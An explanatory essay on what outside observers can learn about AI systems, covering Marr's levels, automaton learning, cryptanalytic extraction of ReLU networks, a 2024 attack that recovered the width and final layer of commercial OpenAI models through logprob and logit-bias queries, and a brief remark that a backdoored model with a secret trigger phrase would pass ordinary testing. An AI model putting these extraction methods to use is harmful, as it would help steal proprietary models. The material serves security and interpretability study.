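# Understanding how an AI system produces its capabilities when it can only be observed from outside

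## What an outside observer sees and what counts as understanding

An AI system can perform a task well even though nobody, including its builders, can say how. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. People choose the training data and the automatic procedure that adjusts these numbers during training, but they don't set the numbers themselves. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of such networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what a model can do and what anyone knows about how it does it.

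An observer who sees a system receive the text "36 + 59" and return "95" can't tell from that one correct answer how the system got it. The system may have looked up the sum in a stored table, used the school method of carrying a digit, or done something that no school teaches. Further evidence may distinguish these possibilities, but the evidence available depends on the observer's access to the system.

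### Evidence from outside and from inside

An observer with external access can draw on four kinds of evidence. Inputs are whatever the system receives, here two numbers and a plus sign. Outputs are whatever it returns, including mistakes. Many language models (networks trained to continue text) write out some reasoning before they answer, and that chain of thought is also an output wherever the user can see it. The system's history includes its training data, training objective, training procedure and any earlier versions. If the training data contained every two-digit sum, for instance, the observer has some reason to suspect that the system memorised its answers. The system's uses are the jobs people give it. If shopkeepers trust a machine to total their customers' bills, the observer can expect it to add correctly.

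Internal access means being able to read, and usually to change, the system's weights and activations. For example, the smallest network that can add 36 and 59 has two inputs and a single unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. With both weights at 1, the unit computes 1 × 36 + 1 × 59 = 95. Training starts from arbitrary weights, say 0.4 and 0.7, which give 55.7, an answer that is 39.3 too low. The training procedure calculates which direction of change in each weight would shrink the error and moves the weight a little that way. After many such steps on many pairs of numbers, both weights settle close to 1, and they stay fixed while the system is in use. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer, and they differ from one input to the next.

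A language model does this on a far larger scale. It turns the characters of "36 + 59" into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of units. Each layer combines results from earlier layers and applies a fixed nonlinear function to some of them, which lets the network compute much more than weighted sums. The network then produces a score for every possible next piece of text, and the model's answer follows from those scores. The model can have hundreds of billions of weights, none of which is labeled with a role such as "carried digit".

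Barez and colleagues write a model as a function *f*<sub>θ</sub> from a set *X* of possible inputs to a set *Y* of possible outputs, where θ stands for the weights. Behavioural study uses pairs (*x*, *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)), with each *x* taken from a finite test set *D* inside *X*. Mechanistic study also uses θ and the activations. Because *D* is finite, it can leave most possible inputs untested. For example, a tester could try all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, but these are a tiny fraction of the sums that someone could type. The behavioural definition also omits the model's history and uses. Outsiders often know something about these, so they have a little more to work with than inputs and outputs.

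An outsider's access to a system depends mostly on the developer's commercial decisions. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the network and look inside. Others sell answers through a website and keep the weights private. Outsiders then cannot read the system's activations or perform an intervention, which means changing an internal part and observing what follows.

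### Predicting, copying and understanding

"Knowing how the system works" can mean several things that are easily confused. An observer *predicts* a system when they can state its output in advance over some range of inputs. They can predict an adder that makes no mistakes by using a pocket calculator, without learning anything about the procedure inside the adder. An observer can also predict a result without predicting every detail. *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, 2023) gives the example of a perfect chess program. The program searches more positions than any observer could follow, yet the observer can be sure that it will win from any position where a win can be forced.

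An observer *copies* a system when they obtain another one that does the same thing. Anyone with the file of weights can duplicate it in minutes, including the whole mechanism. Without the file, an observer can collect the system's answers and train a new network to give the same ones, which may reproduce the behaviour without the mechanism. Someone could copy a system that adds in either way without knowing what addition is. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about an ordinary calculator. A physicist could simulate its circuits finely enough to predict its response to every keypress without using the concept of addition, except for any arithmetic needed to write the simulator.

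To *understand* a system explicitly is to have an account of its mechanism that one can state, reason with, use to rebuild the mechanism, and teach to someone else. One such account is "It adds the units, carries a ten if they come to more than nine, and then adds the tens." This account also covers cases that have never occurred. For example, it implies that the system would answer 85 if something blocked the carrying step. An observer who had only memorised the system's past answers could not work this out.

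### Marr's three levels

An account of a system can cover one aspect and omit others. The most widely used scheme for keeping track of which aspects an account covers comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), he argues that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. His example is an adding machine, the cash register at a supermarket checkout.

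Marr's top level, which he calls computational theory, concerns what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr calls it a theorem that these conditions define addition, but strictly, other operations satisfy them too. One such operation compares two prices in binary, putting a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. It meets all four conditions, with every number cancelling itself, yet it combines 36 and 59 to give 31. It is excluded if we also require that the more expensive of two baskets stays more expensive when the same item is added to both. The mistake doesn't harm Marr's scheme, but it matters for observers because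 a list of true and sensible-looking properties can fit an operation that nobody had in mind.

At the middle level are a representation, meaning a way of writing the numbers, and an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for getting from input to output. Here are three procedures for the sum:

- *Carrying.* Six and nine make fifteen; write 5 and carry 1; three, five and one make nine. The result is 95.
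- *Rounding.* Replace 59 by 60, add 36 to get 96, and take away the extra 1.
- *Looking up.* Find row 36 and column 59 in a stored table of sums and read off the entry.

All three compute the same function over two-digit numbers, and a system could also run the carrying procedure in binary, where 100100 and 111011 add up to 1011111. As Marr points out, a representation makes some information explicit and other information less obvious. Decimal numerals, for example, make it easy to recognize a power of ten but not a power of two, which is easy to recognize in binary.

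The bottom level is the physical realisation. A cash register full of transistors may use the same carrying algorithm as a child with a pencil, and two engineers once used Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, to build a machine that played the standard unbeatable strategy for noughts and crosses. In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) had counted four levels, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

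Marr thought the top level, which concerns what a system computes and why, was the most important. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone, because the feathers make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. This helps an observer without internal access, since inputs, outputs and uses bear most directly on the top level. But the cash register is an easy case, because its makers knew what shops wanted and designed the machine to do it. A neural network is trained on data towards an objective, and nobody writes down the function it is to compute. A network trained on sums below 100 may add correctly in that range and do something else with larger numbers, so the observer also has to find out what it computes.

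Even knowing for certain what a system computes doesn't settle which algorithm it uses. Marr describes the levels as only loosely coupled, and his own work supports this. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed two different algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, both based on the same computational theory. People who ask how a system adds 36 and 59 already know that it adds, and are usually asking about the algorithm.

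### When an account is explicit

Putting something into words is not always enough to make it explicit, so the term needs a closer definition. According to Kirsh (2009), in *Knowledge, Explicit vs Implicit*, people who study the mind commonly define explicit knowledge as what suitable questions can draw out of a person and what the person can express in words. The rest is implicit, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi was referring to it when he argued that people usually know more than they can say.

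Benson-Tilsen sets a stricter standard, by which an idea is explicit for a mind to the extent that the mind can relate it to its other ideas whenever that would be useful. He mentions the formula for the Lefschetz number, a quantity in topology. A reader can look up every symbol in the formula and recite it correctly, yet be unable to draw a single conclusion from it. Under the usual distinction, that reader has explicit knowledge, but by Benson-Tilsen's standard the formula is barely explicit for them, since it connects with almost nothing else they know.

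Mathematicians have also done the reverse, using an idea fluently for years before anyone could state it. Georg Cantor made infinite sequences of arbitrary choices in his proofs without noticing that he was relying on an assumption, which Ernst Zermelo later formulated as the axiom of choice. Once it was stated, mathematicians could work out which theorems depended on it, and some could object to it. Cantor had completed his proofs without stating the axiom, so Zermelo's formulation mainly let mathematicians do more with an idea they were already using.

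In a dialogue about an alien computer, Benson-Tilsen proposes three signs that someone understands a mechanism and does not merely predict it:

1. They can rebuild it from scratch, without going back to the recordings from which they learned about it.
2. They can apply its ideas elsewhere, for example by recognising the same mechanism in a machine that looks quite different, or by inventing something related.
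3. They can teach it, so that a few paragraphs give another person the ability to predict the thing too.

Someone who understands carrying can easily write an adding program from scratch. They can also add 36 minutes to 59 minutes, where the carry comes at sixty and the answer is one hour and thirty-five minutes. The person who duplicated the weights can do neither, although their copy adds perfectly.

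Marr had arrived at something close to the rebuilding test after a disappointment in his own field. In the early 1970s, physiologists recording from single cells in the monkey brain found some that appeared to respond to the sight of a hand. Although they had a form of internal access, their discovery did not enable anyone to program a hand detector, and Marr concluded that it described the cells' behaviour without explaining it. He made the same complaint about his own theory of the cerebellum. Even if it was correct, an engineer could not have learned from it how to program a mechanical arm. Looking inside a system therefore yields evidence, as watching it from outside does, but somebody still has to turn that evidence into an explanation.

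The three tests measure how well a person commands an idea, but not whether the idea is true of the system in question. An observer who watches an adder and then writes a working addition program that carries digits has passed the rebuilding test, even if the adder uses a lookup table. An explicit understanding *of that system* needs an account that is usable in Benson-Tilsen's sense and also matches the procedure the system follows. Introspection and textbooks can provide a usable account, but showing that it matches requires evidence about the system.

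### Having a skill, hiring it, and having a theory of it

Most of the time, people get by without explicit understanding, even of their own abilities. In an earlier essay, *The voyage of novelty*, tsvibt (2023) says that a mind possesses a structure when it can use it, whether or not it can describe it. He knows how to walk, for example, without knowing how he walks. He calls such structure dark matter because one can infer from its effects that it exists, but not what it is. A child who has drilled the school method of addition possesses addition in this sense, but may have no idea why the carried 1 goes where it does.

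People can also use a skill they lack by relying on someone who has it. tsvibt calls this possession by proxy, as when someone who does not understand plumbing hires a plumber. The customer may know a fair amount from outside about what the plumber can do, for example that he can replace a faulty shutoff valve but cannot soundproof a room. This knowledge is useful, but it goes out of date when the plumber learns a new trade. Most people who use an AI system are in this position, as is anyone who owns a copy of its weights. To a surprising degree, its developers are too. They have a theory of the training procedure, but as tsvibt says, knowing how to make something grow is not the same as knowing how it works.

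An outside observer may have a system's inputs and outputs, its history and its uses. The question is therefore which of these allow the observer to predict the system, which to copy it, and which to explain it, and at which of Marr's levels. The one-unit network is the best possible case, because an observer who knows that the system is a single unit of that form can find both weights with two queries. Given the inputs 1 and 0, the network returns the first weight, and given 0 and 1, it returns the second.

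## What questions and answers can recover exactly

Two queries are enough for the one-unit network only because the observer already knows it has one unit. Without some knowledge of that kind, no number of queries can determine what a system computes. The clearest proof of this is about machines far simpler than neural networks.

### Finite machines and finite experiments

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads symbols one at a time, and each symbol either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. In the simplest version, the machine accepts or rejects a string depending on the state it ends in. For example, a machine that reads a's and b's and accepts a string if the number of a's is even needs two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

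In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about such a machine by feeding it symbols and recording the output. He proved that for any finite experiment, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart from the original. Suppose the longest string tried had 1,000 symbols. A second machine could count the symbols, behave exactly like the first for 1,000 of them, and then reverse every answer. The two machines would differ on every string of 1,001 symbols, which is longer than any the experimenter tried.

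The impostor needs about a thousand times as many states as the original, because it has to count. An observer who knows a limit on the number of states can therefore rule out the impostor. If two accepting machines have at most *N* states each and differ at all, they differ on some string of at most 2*N* − 2 symbols. The observer can try every string up to that length, restarting the machine each time. For two states and two letters there are seven such strings: the empty string, a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. Those seven answers determine the machine's behaviour on strings of any length. The number of strings to try rises quickly with the limit, to 524,287 for ten states and about 550 billion for twenty.

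The answers determine the behaviour and the smallest machine that produces it, which may not be the machine being tested. In *Deterministic Automata*, Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) prove, using only responses to inputs, that this smallest machine is unique except for the names of its states. They also draw two ten-state machines that have the same behaviour but different internal structures.

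What an experimenter can learn also depends on whether the system can be restarted. Moore found that an experimenter with a single copy of a machine may be unable to discover which state it started in. One input might distinguish state 1 from state 2 but send states 1 and 3 to the same state, while another distinguishes 1 from 3 but sends 1 and 2 to the same state. Whichever input the experimenter tries first destroys the evidence that the other would have given. As Calude and colleagues recount, this led physicists to use automata as a toy model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Chatbot users are usually in a better position because they can start a new conversation.

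### Learning a machine by asking

The L* algorithm, published by the computer scientist Dana Angluin in 1987, avoids the waste of trying every string by using earlier answers to choose its questions. It asks two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner picks a string and finds out whether the machine accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and a teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a string on which the proposal is wrong.

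The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present a version in which the learner keeps two lists. Access words are strings that lead to different states, and test words are endings that the learner adds to them to tell the states apart. On the machine that accepts an even number of a's, it goes like this:

1. Both lists start with just the empty string. The learner asks about it, and the machine accepts, since zero is even.
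2. The learner adds each letter to the access word. The machine rejects a and accepts b. So far b looks equivalent to the empty string, but a matches nothing on the list, so the learner adds a as a second access word.
3. The learner extends a in the same way. The machine accepts aa, which matches the empty string, and rejects ab, which matches a. Every extension now has a match.
4. The learner draws a machine with two states, "empty string" (accepting) and "a" (rejecting). The letter a switches between them and b changes nothing.
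5. The learner proposes this machine and the teacher confirms it.

That took five membership queries and one equivalence query, as the learner's first proposal was correct. The notes also work through a machine that accepts a string when the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4. The learner asks about the empty string, a and b, gets three rejections, and proposes a one-state machine that rejects everything. The teacher returns the counterexample bbb. The learner uses a binary search through the counterexample to find the point where its proposed machine goes wrong, then adds a state and a test word that distinguishes the new state from the existing one. The second proposal has two states and still rejects everything, so the teacher can return bbb again. The third has four states and is correct.

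If the smallest version of a machine has *m* states and its alphabet has *k* letters, L\* needs at most *m* equivalence queries. It also needs at most *m*²(1 + *k*) membership queries to build its proposals, and a few more to analyse each counterexample. A machine with a thousand states and two letters would take about three million questions, whereas the number of questions needed to try every string up to the safe length has about 600 digits.

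An outside observer of an AI system can keep making membership queries, but nobody can answer equivalence queries. The system's outputs don't show whether a full description of it is correct, and its developers don't know the correct description either. In the first example, the learner had the correct machine after five answers but couldn't know it, because a machine that counts a's but rejects every string longer than 1,000 symbols would have given the same five answers.

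### The price of having no teacher

A combination lock with ten positions and ten symbols for each position has 10,000,000,000 settings, only one of which opens it. The lock can be described as a machine with twelve states. Eleven track how many symbols have been right so far, and one records that a symbol was wrong. With a teacher, L* needs at most 1,584 membership queries, plus a few dozen for the counterexamples if these are not extremely long. Without a teacher, each failed attempt rules out only one setting, so trying them all at one per second takes about 317 years, even if the observer knows that the machine has only twelve states.

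No cleverer strategy exists. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves the equivalent result for secret strings of *n* binary digits by imagining an adversary who hasn't yet chosen the secret. The adversary rejects every attempt while at least two candidates remain. Each rejection rules out at most one candidate, and the replies always remain consistent with some possible secret, so the observer may need 2*ⁿ* − 1 queries. The proof still works if the observer may also propose whole machines but is told only "right" or "wrong". L* therefore depends on the counterexamples for its efficiency, and for the lock, the only counterexample to "it never opens" is the combination itself.

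Angluin also considers a realistic substitute for the teacher. The learner draws inputs at random and compares the proposed machine's answers with the real ones. If they all agree, the learner accepts the proposal. This gives a weaker guarantee that, with high probability, the accepted proposal is wrong on only a small share of inputs drawn the same way. For example, a proposal that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 0.7% chance of passing 500 random tests.

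Most testing of AI systems resembles this, and the lock shows what such testing can miss. The claim "it never opens" is wrong about one setting in ten billion, so it will pass any random test of practical size. It predicts the lock's behavior very well but leaves out that the right combination opens it, which is the lock's only purpose. A language model trained to behave differently when given one secret phrase would pose the same problem to anyone who tested it on ordinary text.

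### Short mechanisms that nobody can infer

The observer of a lock fails because almost every answer is uninformative. Other mechanisms give an informative answer to every question, but the observer still can't infer them because working out what the answers imply would take too long.

In the 1980s the cryptographers Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build pseudorandom functions. Their construction starts with a generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string into one twice as long that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The function's owner picks a secret key of, say, 128 bits. To compute the output for an input such as 0110…, the owner runs the generator on the key and keeps the left half of the result if the first input bit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. The owner then runs the generator on that half, uses the second bit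 to choose again, and continues to the end of the input. A 128-bit input takes 128 steps. Anyone with the key can do this almost instantly, and the program fits on a page.

Someone without the key may ask for the output on any inputs they like, and the answers will look random. If they could predict even one new answer noticeably better than chance, they could tell the function apart from coin tosses, and the generator would be flawed. Yet a handful of answers is almost certainly enough to rule out every key but one, which makes the mechanism identifiable. The observer would still have to find that key among about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer trying a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. All this assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved, although most of modern cryptography depends on it.

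Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used similar assumptions at the end of the 1980s to show that learning itself can be intractable. If codes such as RSA are hard to break, no efficient method can learn every small logical formula, finite automaton or shallow threshold circuit (a simple kind of neural network) from random examples well enough to beat guessing by a useful margin. L* can still learn finite automata efficiently because it chooses its own strings instead of relying on random ones. But Angluin and Michael Kharitonov then found that for logical formulas and threshold circuits, among others, the problem stays intractable even when the learner may ask about any input.

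These results cover the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to recover. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argue in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) that they should be. Inferring a network's weights from chosen inputs resembles recovering a cipher's key from chosen messages, and cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that resist this. Nobody designs neural networks to resist it, so it would be surprising if they did.

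Training is itself an efficient procedure that learns from examples, so if the hardness results hold, it can't learn a pseudorandom function from its examples either. This is another reason to think trained networks might be easy to infer, but it doesn't show that they are. Training begins from random weights that the observer never sees, and a developer could write a keyed function into a network by hand.

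### How bends reveal weights

Outside observers have recovered the weights of one family of networks, those that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces joined at creases. The output changes at a constant rate within each piece and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off.

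Suppose a hidden neuron computes 3*x* − 2*y* + 1, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight of 5. At the input (1, 2) its sum is zero, so a crease runs through that point. On the side where the neuron is on, it adds 15 to the output's slope in the *x* direction and −10 in the *y* direction. On the other side it adds nothing. Every other neuron adds the same slopes on both sides, so subtracting one side's slopes from the other's leaves only this neuron's 15 and −10. Their ratio gives the ratio of the incoming weights, 3 to −2. The bias, the added constant 1, follows because the sum must be zero at (1, 2).

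To find a crease, Carlini and colleagues take a random line through the input space and compare the slopes at its two ends. If the slopes differ, there is a crease between the ends, and repeated halving locates it.

The observer can't tell 3, −2 and 1 with an outgoing weight of 5 from 6, −4 and 2 with an outgoing weight of 2.5, since both give the same output everywhere. They also can't tell the order in which a layer's neurons are stored. Neither ambiguity matters in practice, because all the versions compute the same function. The observer does need to find the sign, because the wrong one gives a different function. They see the slopes change by 15 and −10 across the crease, or by −15 and 10 if they subtract the other way round, but this doesn't show on which side the neuron is on, so they need further queries to find out.

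Deeper layers are harder to recover, but the creases also show how the layers are arranged. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that for almost all networks that meet a mild condition, a first-layer neuron's crease is straight, while a later neuron's crease bends exactly where it crosses the crease of a neuron in an earlier layer. An observer can therefore work out which neuron comes first and calculate the weight between the two from the sharpness of the bend. If the creases of every connected pair cross somewhere, this recovers the architecture and all the hidden weights, up to order and scale. Some pairs' creases don't cross. If one neuron is always off when another is on, the weight between them never affects the output, so queries cannot reveal it.

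In practice, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Carlini and colleagues went further by recovering one layer at a time. Their largest network took images of handwritten digits and had 128 hidden neurons and 100,480 parameters (weights and biases). They extracted it in under an hour with about three million queries, roughly thirty per parameter, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. It helped considerably that they knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as inputs, and received the full output in high precision. In the general case, the time their method needs to settle the signs also grows exponentially.

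Work from 2026 relaxes some of these conditions but stays with small networks in which every neuron connects to the whole of the next layer:

- *Seeing only the label.* *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) covers the case where the observer sees the winning category and no scores. The attack recovered networks with four and six hidden layers, each 16 neurons wide, apart from neurons that never or almost never switch on. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, although these were random noise and not the images that the networks were trained to classify.
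- *Not knowing the architecture.* Many attacks sort their candidate weights into one cluster per neuron and keep searching until the number of clusters matches the known width of the layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) aims to do without that knowledge.
- *Facing a defence.* TraintoDefend modifies how similar the neurons' weights are to one another, which interferes with the sorting. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes a way of sorting that gets round it.

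None of this carries over to a large language model. Its inputs are pieces of text called tokens, so an attacker can't change them by tiny amounts to see how the slope changes. Its layers contain smooth functions without sharp creases, along with components that these attacks can't handle. It is also far larger, and the services that sell access return outputs of limited precision.

### The width of a language model

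An observer can still learn something exact about a language model by starting from the output end. Just before producing its scores, the model computes a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. The final layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights **W** to get one score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. Since *l* is usually much larger than *h*, the scores can't all vary independently.

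A toy model might have a hidden width of two and a vocabulary of four words. Its final layer turns the internal pair (*p*, *q*) into the four scores (*p*, *q*, 2*p* + *q*, *p* − *q*). One prompt might yield (3, 1, 7, 2) and another (1, 2, 4, −1). An observer who sees only the scores will notice that the first two always determine the other two. However many prompts they try, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same two basic lists. The number of basic lists needed, called the rank of the collected outputs, is two here, the same as the hidden width.

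In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack on commercial systems. They first tried it on models with published weights. For Pythia 1.4B, the rank of the outputs rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the model's true width, and then stopped. The method's estimate of the width was off by at most one for five of the six models tested. For GPT-2 Small, it returned 757 instead of 768, and when they inspected the model, they found that it used only 757 of its dimensions.

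Commercial services did not return all the scores. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely next tokens and let customers add a bonus to any token's score. By giving four tokens a large bonus, the researchers could push them into the top five alongside a reference token, measure how far their log-probabilities were from the reference token's, and subtract the bonus. They repeated this for other tokens to get the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, they ran the attack on five of its models as they stood in January 2024.

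| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096. For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also extracted the final layer, but only up to an unknown *h* × *h* mixing of its columns. If the rest of the network undoes the mixing, the scores are the same, so no one can tell from the outputs which version the model uses.

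OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in 2024 to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities alone would not have been enough, because customers who can add bonuses can raise a token's bonus until it becomes the model's top choice, and the bonus required reveals the score. Carlini and colleagues recovered scores to 18 bits of precision this way, using fewer than four queries for each. They also describe a defence in which the provider misleads the observer by padding the final layer with extra dimensions that carry faint random noise. They used it to make GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 dimensions wide.

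Width gives a rough idea of a model's size, but it doesn't show how the model adds 36 and 59. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the final layer, because the earlier layers are nonlinear.

### Copying the behaviour instead

An observer can build a working substitute without the weights by training a new network, called the student, on the system's answers. This method, known as distillation, requires no creases, no high-precision outputs and no knowledge of the architecture, so it works on language models where weight recovery fails. The student may only need to be good at the same task, but to match the original everywhere, it must also reproduce the original's mistakes.

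*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) compares the two approaches on a pair of networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. Its method combines partial weight recovery with training on the original's labels, and it used information that no outsider would have, including the original's activations and weights. The rebuilt networks gave the same label as the originals 56% and 58% of the time. They were closer to the originals than networks made by distillation alone on three measures of similarity, but they were far from exact copies. In tests on artificial networks, the method recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer when they were plain ReLU neurons, which pass on nothing when they are off. It recovered between 51 and 57 when the neurons passed on a small fraction of each negative number.

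Even a student that agreed with the original on every test might work differently inside and give different answers on untested inputs. Recovering the weights does better because it gives the observer the original mechanism. Extracting the digit network produced 100,480 numbers, each correct to about a billionth, apart from differences in order and scale. This gave the observer internal access, but no more of an explanation than someone would have after being handed the file of weights. Explaining the network would still require methods for reading weights.

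L* also leaves the interpretation to the reader. For the first machine, it returns two states, named "empty string" and "a", and a list of four moves between them. With only four moves, a reader sees at once that the machine checks whether the number of a's is even. But the reader has to supply the idea of evenness, which appears nowhere in the list.

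## Systems that behave alike but compute differently

Moore's rival machines always give different outputs for some input string, so an observer who keeps experimenting will eventually tell them apart. Other machines compute differently but return the same output for every input, so no observer can distinguish them by behaviour alone. The best-known example is imaginary, but researchers have since found milder cases in trained networks.

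### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation without thinking. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing every one in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. The computer scientist John McCarthy had briefly raised the same idea in 1956.

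Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has that capacity, but programmers thought of and wrote down every joke it makes. He concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that whether behaviour counts as intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He excluded only certain processes, such as searching a list, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

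The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimated that it would have to search 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. Another objection draws on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to stop searches from growing exponentially. By that standard, a machine that searches 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations isn't intelligent, however well it talks. Block answered that anyone who argues this way already accepts his view, because they are judging the machine by its internal process.

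### What limits on size rule out

The logical possibility of a lookup table is enough for an argument about concepts, but someone studying a real system wants to know whether the system could actually contain one. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each weight of a trillion-weight model could store one whole answer, the model would have room for answers to all 10 billion two-token prompts but not to all 10¹⁵ three-token prompts. So a model that responds sensibly to long prompts an observer makes up can't be looking up a separate entry for each.

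A system that correctly adds two-digit numbers might be looking up the answers in a table, since any computer can store one that small. For pairs of numbers with up to twenty digits, the table would need 10⁴⁰ entries, more than any computer can hold. If a system correctly adds a few dozen such pairs chosen at random, the observer can safely conclude that it isn't relying on a stored list of sums.

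The argument from size depends on the inputs being hard to foresee. A public test with 10,000 questions needs a table of only 10,000 answers, and a system that had memorised them would get full marks. Systems can also mix methods. Block suggested combining a smaller store of conversations with the tricks of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by turning the user's words into questions. Size also doesn't help distinguish between methods that are all compact. A short program can handle twenty-digit sums by carrying in decimal, carrying in binary or rounding.

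### Pictures or descriptions

Psychologists in the 1970s argued over rival, compact explanations of mental images. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard had shown people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. People took longer the further the letter was from upright. One explanation was that people rotated a picture in their minds until it was upright. Other psychologists thought the mind stores abstract descriptions instead, such as a statement that a straight stroke joins two particular points.

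The psychologist John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural experiments could not decide whether the mind represents images as pictures or as descriptions. Either theory has to specify how the mind encodes a stimulus, transforms the encoding, and turns the result into a response. Suppose that every picture has its own description, from which the picture can be computed. The description theory can then copy any step of the picture theory by converting the description into a picture, carrying out the step, and converting the result back. Every state in one theory has a counterpart in the other, so the two predict the same responses, and the same response times if the conversions are fast enough.

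For the tilted letters, Anderson found a copy that needs no conversions. The description lists the letter's strokes, their lengths, the angles between them and the angle of the whole letter. The mind changes that last angle a little at a time until the letter is upright, which takes longer for a larger tilt, as turning a picture does. The proof covers only pairs of theories in which the copy preserves every distinction the original makes. A description without colour, for instance, couldn't copy a picture that included it.

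Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected the assumption that an invertible function links the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Much of the disagreement is about what a theorist may assume about a rival theory's processes. The description theory can match any pattern of response times if conversions take no time, but if each conversion takes a known amount of time, the theory predicts delays that an experimenter can look for.

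Anderson accepted that simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice, and that physiological evidence could in principle settle it. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* says more generally that a researcher needs indirect evidence about the states between input and output to choose between programs with the same behaviour. According to the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, the main evidence of this sort is relative complexity, for example how much longer one input takes to process than another.

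Anderson also agreed with critics who felt that the distinction between two theories is almost meaningless if they match step for step. His theorem is therefore less worrying than it first appears. Rival theories that reach the same answers through different steps are a bigger problem for an observer who wants to know how a system works.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that small networks trained on this task learned a procedure based on angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues later showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks of similar design often learn a different procedure.

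The *clock* procedure places each number on a circle and adds the angles. Measured clockwise from twelve, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. They add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. A network doesn't store angles directly. It stores the cosine and sine of each one, and multiplies them together using identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

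The *pizza* procedure averages the two positions. For 8 and 6, this gives the midpoint of the straight line between them, which lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint between 9 and 5 also lies in that direction, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is 1 itself, directly opposite 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can determine the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls. The lines for the different sums divide the circle into slices, like a pizza.

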